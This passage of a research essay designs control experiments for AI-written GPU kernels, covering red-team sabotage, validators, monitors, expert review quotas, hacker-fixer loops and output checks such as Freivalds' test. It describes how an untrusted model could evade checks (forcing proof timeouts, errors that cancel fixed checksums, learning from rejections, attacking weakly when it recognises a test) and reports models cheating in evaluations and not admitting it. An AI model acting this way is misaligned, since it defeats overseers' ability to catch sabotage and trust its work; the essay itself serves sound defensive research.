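| Logic, such as how to break ties | 858 | 14.9% |
| Edges of arrays and loops | 1,735 | 22.9% |
| Missing or weakened barriers | 400 | 27.8% |
| Numerical precision | 271 | 78.6% |

The average miss rate is low mainly because nearly half the defects are arithmetic slips, which random inputs expose easily. If each kind of defect had equal weight, the miss rate would be about 28 per cent. A control experiment should therefore give a separate miss rate for each kind.

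Changes of unclear status can affect the miss rate even more than the mix does. *KernelMutate* generated 1,646 changed kernels and set aside 571, most of them because the kernel had already failed before the change. Five random tests caught 539 of the rest. Further searches proved that another 77 behaved differently from the original, and 450 remained unresolved. The miss rate is 12.5 per cent (77 out of 616) if the unresolved cases are excluded, and 49 per cent if they are all counted as defects. Experimenters should report both figures.

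A small set of planted bugs cannot show which test strategies are best. The same team tried eleven strategies on ten bugs that Sarkar had planted, and every strategy caught all ten. The strategies differed on correct kernels, where several raised no false alarms and two wrongly flagged 7 of 16.

### Let the red team choose its own defects

Planted defects are easier to catch than defects an adversary chooses, because the rules for planting them are not designed around the checks. A defect picked at random from the 7,384 has about a one in six chance of passing KernelBench's standard test. An adversary who knew which defects the test misses would pick only from those and pass every time. The rules also make only one change at a time, and Du and colleagues acknowledge that the rules cannot produce faults that depend on several places in the code or on the GPU's specialised matrix circuits.

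The red team therefore supplies defective candidates. Each must break one of the written rules and achieve a speedup within the range of the honest runs, since the blue team would have no reason to accept a kernel that saved no time. If the defect is withheld effort, the candidate should still look like a worthwhile improvement. The red team spreads its candidates across all the properties, and the judge confirms that each has a real defect.

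Planted defects remain useful for development. The blue team can rerun thousands of them after every change to its checks. The whole study by Du and colleagues took only about 30 hours on one GPU. The red team's defects take much more work, so experimenters should save them for questions they cannot answer with planted ones.

### Run cheap checks first and ration the experts

In real use, the blue team would reject a candidate at the first failed check, so it should start with the checks that need the fewest resources. A ban on file and network access takes almost no effort to enforce. Tests, a memory checker and timing need a GPU, while proof attempts and monitors need a capable model. Expert review should come last because experts are the scarcest resource.

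Repeating a cheap check is often poor value. *KernelMutate* gives the cost of several test strategies on 838 AI-written kernels:

| Test strategy | GPU hours per 1,000 kernels | Kernels found to fail in 32-bit |
|---|---|---|
| 5 random inputs | 24.7 | 177 |
| 32 random inputs | 87.0 | 179 |
| 32 boundary inputs | 114.4 | 309 |
| Mixed inputs chosen from the source code | 57.5 | 297 |
| Fixed schedule of mixed inputs | 77.7 | 313 |

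Going from 5 to 32 random inputs took three and a half times as much compute and found two more failures. The mixed strategies appear to need little compute partly because they stop at the first failure, and many kernels failed early on 16-bit inputs. Even so, a blue team gains more from adding a second kind of input than from adding more inputs of the same kind.

During the experiment, the blue team should run every automatic check on every defect, even after one check has caught it. Otherwise, the team won't learn whether later checks would have caught the same defect, and so can't measure how much the checks overlap.

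Experts should review a fixed number of cases, set in advance. Without a limit, a blue team could make any set of safeguards look good by having people read everything. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* gives a worked example in which people review the 0.5 per cent of outputs that a monitor scores as most suspicious, which would be 50 out of 10,000. A few of the reviews should go to randomly chosen candidates that passed every check, so that a low suspicion score never guarantees that a candidate avoids review. The blue team also needs a rule for flagged candidates that exceed the quota, and the simplest is to run the reference instead.

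The experts should not know which cases are sabotaged or how many there are. They may still be more alert than reviewers at work, because they know someone has planted defects. The same paper warns that human auditors become less vigilant over long periods without incidents and suggests regular simulated attacks to keep them responsive.

### Harden the safeguards over several rounds

One round of attack and repair is rarely enough, because closing one gap often leads the attacker to another. UK AISI has run several such rounds on ordinary coding agents, and its blue team built a monitoring system that caught most of the sabotage attempts.

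*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) is the closest precedent for kernels. It automates the rounds with three roles. A hacker model tries to get full marks from a validator without doing the task, and a fixer model changes the validator to reject that trick. A solver attempts the task honestly, and the change takes effect only if the honest solution still passes. The loop repeats until the hacker fails three times in a row or the loop reaches its round limit. Tasks that use the same validator code also share fixes.

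Gemini 3 Flash played both hacker and fixer. The researchers then tested the hardened validators against stronger models, which tried either to carry out exploits from public reports or to find their own:

| Attack | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| KernelBench, known exploits, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62% | 0% |
| KernelBench, own ideas, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0% |
| KernelBench, own ideas, Claude Opus 4.7 | 61% | 0% |
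| Terminal Bench, known exploits, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50% | 39% |
| Terminal Bench, own ideas, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39% | 17% |

Terminal Bench consists of varied command-line tasks, whereas all the KernelBench tasks in the study share one validator. That probably explains much of the difference, and it favours kernel work because fixing the validator for one task can protect all the others.

The final KernelBench validator stopped every attack, but it also rejected every honest solution in the test set. To save time, Zhong and colleagues had replaced the solver with the fixed reference solution, which never used the standard method for loading custom kernels, so the fixer blocked that method along with the exploits. An extra repair step relaxed the two rules responsible, after which the validator accepted 98 per cent of Gemini's honest solutions and 92 per cent of Claude's, and still stopped every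 attack. On Terminal Bench, which had a real solver, the share of honest solutions accepted fell from 76 to 65 per cent. A control experiment should therefore run fresh honest kernels through the safeguards after every round.

Progress was also uneven. With the over-strict rules relaxed, 2 per cent of Gemini 3.1 Pro's own attacks on KernelBench succeeded after round 2, but 61 per cent did after round 5 and none from round 8 onwards. A blue team that stops after one good round could keep a bad version, so it should retest every earlier defect in each round.

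The study supports giving the red team full knowledge of the safeguards. When the hacker could neither read the validator's code nor share fixes, the loop stopped after two rounds without reducing Claude's 61 per cent success rate. When the hacker could read the code but still not share fixes, the final success rate was zero.

These results concern reward hacking rather than sabotage. An attack on KernelBench counted as successful only if the reported speedup was at least 12-fold. A kernel with a believable 2-fold speedup and a small, harmful error would have counted as a failed attack, even if the validator had accepted it. The attackers in the final test also had no access to the validator's code. A control experiment has to cover the harder cases, including both subtle sabotage with a believable speedup and attackers who can read the validator's code.

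If the blue team sees each successful attack in full between rounds, it may block that one example and leave similar attacks possible. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* suggests restricting the blue team's knowledge of the details. Du and colleagues provide some evidence that this would do little to weaken its defences. They asked a model to write tests for 1,154 planted defects that KernelBench's standard inputs had missed. The model caught 61 per cent when told only about the general kinds of fault and the safe range of inputs, and 57 per cent when it also saw examples of the actual defects. It made more attempts without the examples, so the difference may not be real, but the examples gave no clear advantage.

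A red team that wants the model deployed soon has a reason to attack less hard than it could. The 2024 paper proposes paying red-team members partly by the flaws they find, choosing people without stock options in the developer, or bringing in outside organisations.

### Keep the final test unseen

Before the first round, the experimenters set aside some tasks for the final test and keep them hidden from the blue team. Once the safeguards are finished, a red team that knows them supplies new defects for those tasks. If the blue team changes anything after seeing the results, it needs another set of unseen tasks.

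Checks look better on the defects used to develop them. Du and colleagues used each task's known defects to choose its two best test inputs, which caught 98.0 per cent of those defects. When they chose the inputs using half of the defects and scored them on the other half, the inputs caught 94.8 per cent. The miss rate rose from 2.0 to 5.2 per cent, even though both halves came from the same tasks and rules. New tasks and a determined red team would probably widen the gap.

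The split should therefore be by underlying idea as well as by individual file. If the red team writes ten versions of one defect and five end up in the development set, the blue team has in effect already seen the other five.

### What to measure

Four measures cover the harm, the lost benefit and the cost:

- **Miss rate for each property:** the share of defective candidates that the whole set of safeguards accepts.
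- **False-reject rate:** the share of sound honest candidates that it rejects.
- **Speedup kept:** the total reference time divided by the total time after every rejected kernel goes back to the reference.
- **Expert hours:** the time people spend for every 1,000 candidates.

Suppose 20 kernels take one second each in their reference form and the honest candidates are four times as fast. Accepting all the candidates cuts the total from 20 seconds to 5. If the safeguards wrongly reject two, those kernels run in their reference form, so the total is 18 × 0.25 + 2 = 6.5 seconds and the speedup falls from 4-fold to about 3.1-fold. In the earlier example with 100-fold speedups, rejecting one kernel in ten left only about a 9-fold speedup. In both cases the team still saves 90 per cent of the time it would have saved by accepting every candidate, so experimenters should report this percentage as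 well as the speedup.

No single number can rank two sets of safeguards. Li and colleagues used KernelAudit and six existing validators to choose one kernel for each of 232 tasks from a pool of 1,160 candidates. KernelAudit delivered a kernel for only 62 tasks, and at most 2 of those were unsafe by the study's standards. The other validators delivered kernels for 40 to 90 per cent of the tasks, but between 15 and 41 per cent of their choices were unsafe. A developer who can accept slow code would prefer KernelAudit, but one who needs most of the speedups might not. Reporting the miss rate at several alarm thresholds would let each developer choose their own balance between safety and speed.

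### When two checks miss the same defects

Suppose tests catch 80 per cent of the red team's defects and a monitor catches 70 per cent. They miss 20 and 30 per cent. If their failures are independent, both miss

0.20 × 0.30 = 0.06,

or 6 per cent. If the monitor misses everything that the tests miss, the combined miss rate is 20 per cent, and the monitor adds no protection.

In an experiment with 200 defects, the tests might miss 40 and the monitor 60. Both would miss about 12 if their failures were independent, and 40 if they overlapped completely. Counting the defects that both miss shows where the true figure lies between these two. If the experimenters count 30, the combined miss rate is 15 per cent. The monitor then catches only 10 of the 40 defects that get past the tests, or 25 per cent, compared with 70 per cent of all defects.

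This kind of overlap is common among similar checks. Du and colleagues found 643 planted defects that got past both KernelBench's standard inputs and every earlier improvement in their comparison. These were about half of the defects that the standard inputs missed. All of the improvements included the standard inputs, so some overlap was inevitable. A blue team should expect less overlap between checks that work differently, such as a test and a proof, but it still has to measure the overlap.

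### How much a perfect score proves

If the true miss rate is m, the chance of catching n independent defects in a row is (1 − m)ⁿ. The largest miss rate still compatible with a perfect score, at 95 per cent confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent:

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Sarkar's validator caught all 9 planted bugs, but by the formula its true miss rate could be as high as 28 per cent. If it caught all of 150 defects, the upper limit would be about 2 per cent. If it missed 5 of them, the observed miss rate would be 3.3 per cent and the upper limit about 7 per cent.

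The same formula applies to false alarms. Sarkar's validator also passed all 15 correct kernels, which is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 18 per cent.

Measuring the miss rate separately for each property requires many more defects. If a red team spreads 150 defects evenly over seven properties, each gets about 21, and even if all 21 are caught, the true miss rate could be as high as 13 per cent. Lowering this limit to 2 per cent for every property would take about 1,050 defects. A team that cannot produce that many should concentrate on outside effects and memory faults, where a single miss could do lasting damage.

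Variations on one idea are not independent defects. In the hacker-fixer study, all 133 attempts to carry out a known exploit with Gemini failed against the final KernelBench validator, which would put the limit at about 2 per cent if the attempts were independent. But they came from only 15 strategies, each tried about nine times. If attempts within a strategy nearly always succeed or fail together, the effective sample is closer to 15 and the limit closer to 18 per cent.

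These limits also apply only to defects like those in the experiment. If the red team didn't think of the best attack, increasing the sample size won't correct for that.

### If the red team is weaker than the model

*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* states that a control evaluation gives strong evidence only if the red team is better than the model at getting past the safeguards. The paper identifies no reliable way to demonstrate this, and expresses doubt that the condition can hold for sufficiently capable models.

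It replies that the red team has advantages a model at work lacks. The red team can retry a failed attack, whereas a real saboteur risks exposure with each attempt. The red team can also read the developer's security procedures and get help from trusted models. The hacker-fixer study supports the point that access to information helps an attacker. On one task, a weaker model that could read the validator's code succeeded twice with a method that never appeared in 49 attempts without that access.

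Repeated attempts help the blue team less with kernels than with most other work, because a missing barrier looks like an ordinary mistake. An untrusted model might therefore learn from a rejection without giving itself away. The blue team can limit this by telling the model only that its kernel failed, though honest work will suffer from the lack of detail.

Developers can also strengthen the red team. UK AISI notes that control evaluations currently rely on researchers to find the most effective attack strategies, and suggests training red-team models by reinforcement learning instead. For kernels, the red team should at least have the untrusted model itself, with its best scaffold, because a weaker model may be unable to write a defective kernel that is also fast. Experimenters can then give the red team more time or a stronger model and repeat the final test. If the miss rate rises from,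 say, 5 to 15 per cent, the first figure reflected the red team's limits more than the quality of the safeguards. Experimenters also need to repeat the test for each new untrusted model.

### If the honest runs contain cheating

Models often cheat without being told to. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) reports cheating in all the capability evaluations it covers and warns that this can invalidate the results. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4. CyberScoop quotes the institute as saying that models did not reliably admit to cheating when asked. Those were cybersecurity tasks, but reward hacking is also well known in kernel work.

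Cheating in the honest runs would put the alarm threshold in the wrong place. Suppose 86 of 1,000 supposedly honest kernels are faulty, and the monitor correctly gives them the highest scores. A blue team that aims to flag 5 per cent sets the threshold at the 50th-highest score, so it flags only faulty kernels. A lower threshold could flag all 86, plus 5 per cent of the 914 sound ones, and still meet the target for false alarms. Any sabotaged kernel that scores between the two thresholds would be missed unnecessarily. Faked speedups would also exaggerate how much the safeguards slow the code.

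Experimenters can largely avoid this by auditing the honest kernels before they set the threshold, using slower and stricter methods than the blue team will have. If the audit used the blue team's own checks, any fault those checks miss would count as honest work. Experimenters should set the threshold on the kernels that pass the audit and keep the faulty ones as a separate group with its own miss rate. That rate shows how well the safeguards catch accidental defects and reward hacks, which a developer also needs to know. The audit will miss some faults, so experts should check a random sample of the kernels that pass.

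### If the model recognises the test

Models can often tell a test from real work. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, asked 12 models whether transcripts came from evaluations or from real use. Given one transcript of each kind, the models would rate the evaluation as more test-like 76 to 89 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. These figures measure how well models can detect tests when asked. Models less often mention unprompted that they may be in a test. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites a rate of about 9 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7 in one alignment evaluation.

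It is less clear whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. In *SayDo* (2026), a study of models controlling robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 per cent of the hazardous episodes where its reasoning mentioned a possible test and in 39 per cent of those where it did not. The study still found no systematic influence on outcomes. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews research that is also mixed, with some experiments finding clear shifts towards safer behaviour and others finding at most small effects.

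Whether a model recognises the test matters less in a control experiment than in an alignment test, because the experimenters already assume bad intent. Recognition can still distort the result, since the model might deliberately attack badly and make the safeguards look better than they are. Experimenters can check for this by comparing the model's defects with those written by people and other models. If the untrusted model writes the fastest honest kernels but the most easily caught defects, they should suspect that it is holding back.

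The model might also take more care in honest runs that it recognises as a test. Its kernels would then contain fewer oddities than those it writes in everyday work, and a threshold set on them would flag too much honest code in real use. KernelBench tasks are a poor choice because they are public and models may know them well. Requests copied from the developer's own projects, with the usual tools and instructions, should be harder to recognise. *EvalDetectBench* recommends measuring how recognisable a test is and publishing that measurement with the results.

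The developer can then check the honest runs directly against real use. If the threshold flagged 2 per cent of sound kernels in the experiment but flags 10 per cent of those the model writes in real use, the two sets of kernels differ. The developer should find out why before relying on the experiment's other figures.

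## What should be done with code that cannot be verified?

If nobody can verify a candidate, the safest choice is to run the reference and give up the speedup. Where the reference is too slow, a developer can run the candidate and check its results in production, or limit the model from the start to code that is easier to verify.

A validator should accept a candidate when the evidence is good enough, reject it when it finds a fault, and otherwise abstain. It might abstain because a proof attempt ran out of time or because the reference was too unstable to test against. The reference runs after either a rejection or an abstention, but after an abstention the team can still look for more evidence, such as an expert's review.

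An abstention should never lead to acceptance by default. The untrusted model controls how hard its code is to analyse, so a model attempting sabotage could write code that makes every proof attempt time out, and an impatient team might then accept it.

### The cost of falling back

Suppose the kernels that fall back account for a share f of the reference's running time, and all the others run s times as fast. The overall speedup is

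1 / (f + (1 − f) / s)

If 90 per cent of the workload, measured by original running time, runs twice as fast and 10 per cent falls back, the overall speedup is 1 / (0.1 + 0.45) ≈ 1.82. Accepting everything would have given 2, so the team loses little. But the speedup can never exceed 1/f, where f is the fraction that falls back. With 10 per cent falling back, even infinitely fast kernels would make the workload only 10 times as fast.

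For many common operations, the fallback can be an expert-written library version that the developer already trusts, rather than the slow reference. Suppose the accepted kernels run 90 per cent of the work 10 times as fast as the reference, and a library runs the rest 8 times as fast. The overall speedup is then 9.8-fold, compared with 5.3-fold if the rest runs on the reference.

A team can also accept a kernel for some inputs and fall back for the rest. Veit gives the example of an attention kernel written for vectors of length 64, 128 or 256. Its specification requires an error message for any other length, because a kernel that runs on length 96 without an error may return a badly wrong answer. The calling program should check the length, since an untrusted kernel might have been written to misreport its limits.

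Whether to accept the remaining risk depends on the size of the possible damage. If a kernel saves $1,000 in computing costs and a defect would cost $100,000, using the kernel makes sense only if the chance of a defect is below 1 per cent. No realistic speedup would justify giving unverified code permission to both read a model's weights and open network connections.

### KernelAudit's selection experiment

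One experiment shows how much a strict validator can give up. KernelAudit and six other validators each chose kernels for 232 tasks, with five candidates per task. Claude Opus 4.5 had written 696 of the 1,160 candidates. KernelAudit took the fastest candidate that passed, or the first one that passed if it had no reliable timings. The other six each took the first candidate they accepted. Human reviewers then judged the selected kernels without knowing which validator had chosen them.

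| Validator | Tasks that received a kernel | Share of those kernels judged unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| KernelAudit | 26.7% | 1.6–3.2% |
| CUDA-Agent | 40.1% | 15.1% |
| MusaCoder | 72.0% | 29.9% |
| DeepReinforce | 73.7% | 30.4% |
| robust-kbench | 74.6% | 40.5% |
| KernelBench | 78.9% | 35.0% |
| KernelGYM | 90.5% | 34.8% |

KernelGYM chose 73 unsafe kernels and 137 others, while KernelAudit chose one or two unsafe kernels and about 60 sound ones. A developer who switched from KernelGYM to KernelAudit would avoid nearly all the unsafe kernels but lose more than half of the others. If all the tasks took equally long and every chosen kernel doubled the speed, the overall speedup would fall from 1.83x to 1.15x.

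Most of the lost coverage came from missing evidence. Of the 1,160 candidates, 184 passed the audit, 187 failed, and 789 were inconclusive. Better references and more complete test records might therefore raise coverage without loosening the standard.

The experiment has several limits. Li and colleagues reused existing audit records instead of running the candidates again. The records are complete for 204 candidates, but those for the other 956 are older and lack some of the current checks. The reviewers had finished before the audit was updated, and one of KernelAudit's 62 choices has no human label, so the unsafe share of its choices is given as a range.

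"Unsafe" again includes undeclared library use, which is why KernelAudit's one known unsafe choice counts as unsafe. Kernels written by a saboteur might also pass the audit more often than these, which were not written to evade it.

The results provide little evidence about how much real speed a strict audit loses. Only 6 of the 232 tasks received a kernel that passed the audit and had a confirmed speedup, and only 2 of those kernels were more than twice as fast as the reference.

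### Freivalds' test for a matrix product

Even if nobody can verify a kernel in advance, its results may be easy to check. Suppose a kernel multiplies two n × n matrices A and B and returns C. Repeating the multiplication would check the answer but lose the speedup. In 1977 the mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds published a test that needs much less computation. The checker draws a vector r of n random zeros and ones, computes Br and then A(Br), and compares the result with Cr. In exact arithmetic, the two are equal if C is correct, so any difference proves that C is wrong.

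A wrong C can pass by luck, but the chance is at most one half. Let D = AB − C, so that the test passes only if every entry of Dr is zero. If C is wrong, D has a nonzero entry in some row i and column j. Entry i of Dr is then

D[i,j] × r[j] + (the terms from all other columns)

If every other random number is held fixed, changing r[j] from 0 to 1 changes this entry by D[i,j]. Since D[i,j] is not zero, the entry can be zero for at most one of the two values. Both values are equally likely, so the test misses the error with probability at most one half. With k independent vectors the probability is at most 2⁻ᵏ, which is less than one in a million for 20 vectors.

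*Gaussian Variant of Freivalds' Algorithm for Efficient and Reliable Matrix Product Verification* (Ji, Mascagni and Li, 2017) gives an example in which a fault swaps the two columns of a matrix product. The correct product has rows (5, 6) and (7, 6), and the faulty one has rows (6, 5) and (6, 7).

| r | Correct matrix times r | Faulty matrix times r | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | missed |
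| (1, 0) | (5, 7) | (6, 6) | caught |
| (0, 1) | (6, 6) | (5, 7) | caught |
| (1, 1) | (11, 13) | (11, 13) | missed |

Multiplying by the vector (1, 1) adds up each row. Many schemes for detecting hardware faults rely on fixed sums like this, because hardware faults are not deliberate. A saboteur who knew the vector could choose errors that cancel out, so the checker should draw r only after the kernel has returned C. It should also use its own copies of A and B, in case the kernel has altered the originals.

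The test needs three multiplications of a matrix by a vector, each taking n(2n − 1) operations. The full product takes n²(2n − 1). The ratio is

3n(2n − 1) / n²(2n − 1) = 3/n

For n = 4,096, one trial therefore costs about 1/1,365 of the multiplication.

In practice the saving is much smaller, because a GPU takes longer to read the matrices than to do the test's arithmetic. The test must read both inputs and the result. By the H100 limits calculated earlier, this reading takes 0.03 milliseconds and the multiplication takes 0.14, so the test takes at least a fifth as long as the multiplication. Extra trials add little time if the checker applies all its random vectors in one pass.

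In *Sketching the Error, Not the Product*, Napolean, Srivastava and Periathambi (2026) timed the test on an H100. It took 0.25 milliseconds for a somewhat larger product, while recomputing the whole result at higher precision and comparing the two took 5.8 milliseconds. But the original multiplication takes only about 0.35 milliseconds when nothing else is using the GPU. Their own method, which can also locate the wrong entries, adds 25 to 225 per cent to the multiplication's time even when it finds no error. Testing every product could therefore use up much of a kernel's speedup.

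The test does not help when a kernel multiplies a matrix by a single vector, because checking the result takes about as much work as computing it again (*Maverick*, 2026).

### How rounding weakens the guarantee

With ordinary floating-point numbers, A(Br) and Cr usually differ slightly even when the kernel is sound. The checker has to allow some difference ε, which lets small errors through. Ji and colleagues analyse a version that draws the entries of r from a normal distribution (a bell curve) instead of using zeros and ones. They show that a faulty product passes with probability at most

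2Φ(ε/σ) − 1,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ measures the error in the worst row (the square root of the sum of its squared errors). If σ is ten times ε, one trial misses the fault at most 8 per cent of the time, and three trials miss it at most 0.05 per cent of the time. If σ is only half of ε, the limit for one trial is 95 per cent, which is almost no protection.

The usual formula for ε does not work for the number formats common in AI. It requires the length of the sum times the format's rounding unit to be at most 0.01, but for sums of 4,096 terms in bf16 this is about 32. Khosla (2026), in *Calibrating the Checksum*, therefore measured the differences in 20,000 correct products and set a limit meant to raise one false alarm per million products. When Khosla flipped single bits in finished results and compared row sums, the check caught 76 per cent of flips in the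 exponent, which sets a number's order of magnitude. It caught no errors in 600 further samples where Khosla flipped between one and four of the lowest bits, changing each affected number by roughly 0.4 to 3 per cent.

Those faults were random, and deliberate ones could be harder to catch. One example is the kernel that makes every result 0.1 per cent too large. By a rough calculation for Khosla's random matrices, it would shift even the most affected of the 4,096 row sums by only about 40 per cent of the limit, so it would usually pass.

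The check is more sensitive if it runs before the final rounding. GPUs normally add up bf16 products in 32 bits and discard half of those bits when they store the result. Napolean and colleagues have the kernel return the 32-bit result, which they check and then round. For sums of 4,096 products, they estimate that the additional memory traffic takes about 11 per cent of the multiplication's time. The check would still miss errors smaller than the 32-bit rounding. Kernels that multiply integers avoid this problem if the results fit their number format, because the test can then use exact arithmetic.

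The test also cannot check a product that a fused kernel never stores, such as one of the two matrix products in fused attention. Developers can instead build a check into the kernel. *V-ABFT* (2026) describes matrix kernels on Ascend chips that lose 12 per cent of their speed on average to such checks. But an untrusted model could tamper with a check inside its own code, so this works only if somebody other than the model writes the kernel.

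### Recomputing a sample

For operations without a cheap test, the developer can run both versions on a random sample of production calls and compare the results. If the kernel is s times as fast as the reference and the developer rechecks a share q of the calls, the remaining speedup is

1 / (1/s + q)

Rechecking 1 per cent of calls reduces a 2-fold speedup to 1.96-fold, but it reduces a 100-fold speedup to 50-fold, because each recheck then takes as long as 100 unchecked calls. Rechecking 0.1 per cent of calls would reduce the 100-fold speedup to 91-fold.

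The sampling rate also determines how many wrong results the kernel produces before the developer catches a defect. If each wrong result has a 1 per cent chance of being rechecked, the developer catches the defect after 100 wrong results on average, and within about 300 with 95 per cent probability. These numbers are the same for common and rare defects, though a rare defect takes longer to produce that many errors. They hold if the comparison reveals the error and the kernel cannot detect which calls the developer will recheck.

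Sampling is therefore suitable when the developer can undo the damage, as in a training run with saved copies of the model. It is a poor safeguard when a single wrong result could do serious harm, because the sample will probably miss it.

Rechecking a few entries of each result takes less work than rechecking all of them, but it catches fewer defects. Checking 300 random entries will probably expose a kernel that corrupts 1 per cent of a matrix, but almost never one that corrupts a single entry out of 16.8 million. Freivalds' test with one vector would catch that single error at least half the time, if the error were large enough to distinguish from rounding.

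### Keeping unverified code away from other data

Checks on the output cannot show whether a kernel has read another user's data or written elsewhere in memory. *Guardian* (2024) describes a system that confines each kernel to its own program's region of memory when several programs share a GPU. It inserts a bounds check before every instruction that reads or writes memory. Programs cannot access the GPU directly, so they send their requests to a trusted manager, and only the manager can run kernels.

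Such a system could contain an untrusted kernel without anyone having to understand its code. The kernel could still damage anything inside its own region, so the developer should put only its output, its working memory and copies of its inputs there. Isolation doesn't check the values the kernel returns, so the developer also has to test the output.

### Restricting what the model may write

A developer can avoid many of these problems by deciding in advance what kind of code to accept. The strictest option is a verified language such as Kuiper, in which every kernel must come with a proof. Martínez and Sorensen report that the checking adds nothing to the running time, and that some of Kuiper's matrix kernels are competitive with cuBLAS, Nvidia's matrix library. AI-written Kuiper kernels are still slower than hand-tuned code, which so far seems to be mainly because it is hard to write fast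 code together with its proof.

Another option is a scheduling language, in which the model chooses how to rearrange a program but does not write the final code. *Exo-GPU* (Akeley, Ikarashi and Ragan-Kelley, 2026) starts from a short, simple program and transforms it through a series of rewrites. The tool checks that each rewrite preserves the result, treating the program as if a single thread ran it. For example, it swaps two statements only if neither affects the other. A final check simulates the parallel version and looks for missing barriers and similar faults.

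Akeley and colleagues used the language to write matrix multiplications for the H100 that reached over 80 per cent of the chip's theoretical peak on large matrices and sometimes beat cuBLAS. Their kernels for multiplying a matrix by a vector were usually slightly slower than Nvidia's. The restriction therefore slowed the code little on these tasks, though the experiment did not involve an AI model.

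The guarantee has gaps that matter more with an untrusted author. The tool could not prove two of the rewrites in the fast matrix kernels, so Akeley and colleagues marked them as unsafe and applied them anyway. A blue team should block that option or have an expert approve each use. The final check also covers only one set of matrix sizes at a time, and takes about two minutes for matrices with 4,096 rows and columns. Veit points out that preserving a program's meaning does not help if the original does not specify how precisely to add up its numbers.

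Compilers can impose a similar restriction on ordinary processor code. In autotuning, a program tries many versions of a loop and keeps the fastest. *Agentic Auto-Scheduling* (Merouani, Kara Bernou and Baghdadi, 2025) describes ComPilot, a system in which a language model guides this search. The model chooses from nine transformations, such as splitting a loop into tiles or running its steps in parallel. The compiler checks whether each proposal would break a dependency between steps, writes the new code and reports its speed.

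Of the proposals, 36 per cent produced code that ran, 31 per cent were malformed, and the compiler blocked the other 33 per cent because they could have changed the result. Across 150 test cases, a single session typically made the code 2.66 times as fast, and the best of five sessions made it 3.54 times as fast. The model was Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is much weaker than current models.

Some programs gained almost nothing, and Merouani and colleagues suspect that these needed transformations outside the nine. They also compared ComPilot with Pluto, a conventional optimiser with a wider range of transformations. ComPilot's best-of-five code was 2.94 times as fast as Pluto's overall, but only 0.82 times as fast on the largest inputs.

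Under such a restriction, a saboteur can produce wrong results only by finding an error in the compiler's checks. The team should still test the final code, because the model sees which proposals the compiler accepts and could use this to search for such an error. The model could also choose slow transformations on purpose, but this is easier to counter than withheld effort in free-form code. A trusted model or an automatic search can try the same list of transformations and may find a faster combination.

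The biggest drawback of these restrictions may be the speedups they rule out. ComPilot's transformations rearrange the steps of a calculation but cannot introduce a new method such as online softmax. A trusted expert could write the new method and prove it equivalent to the old one, leaving the untrusted model to choose only how to arrange the loops.
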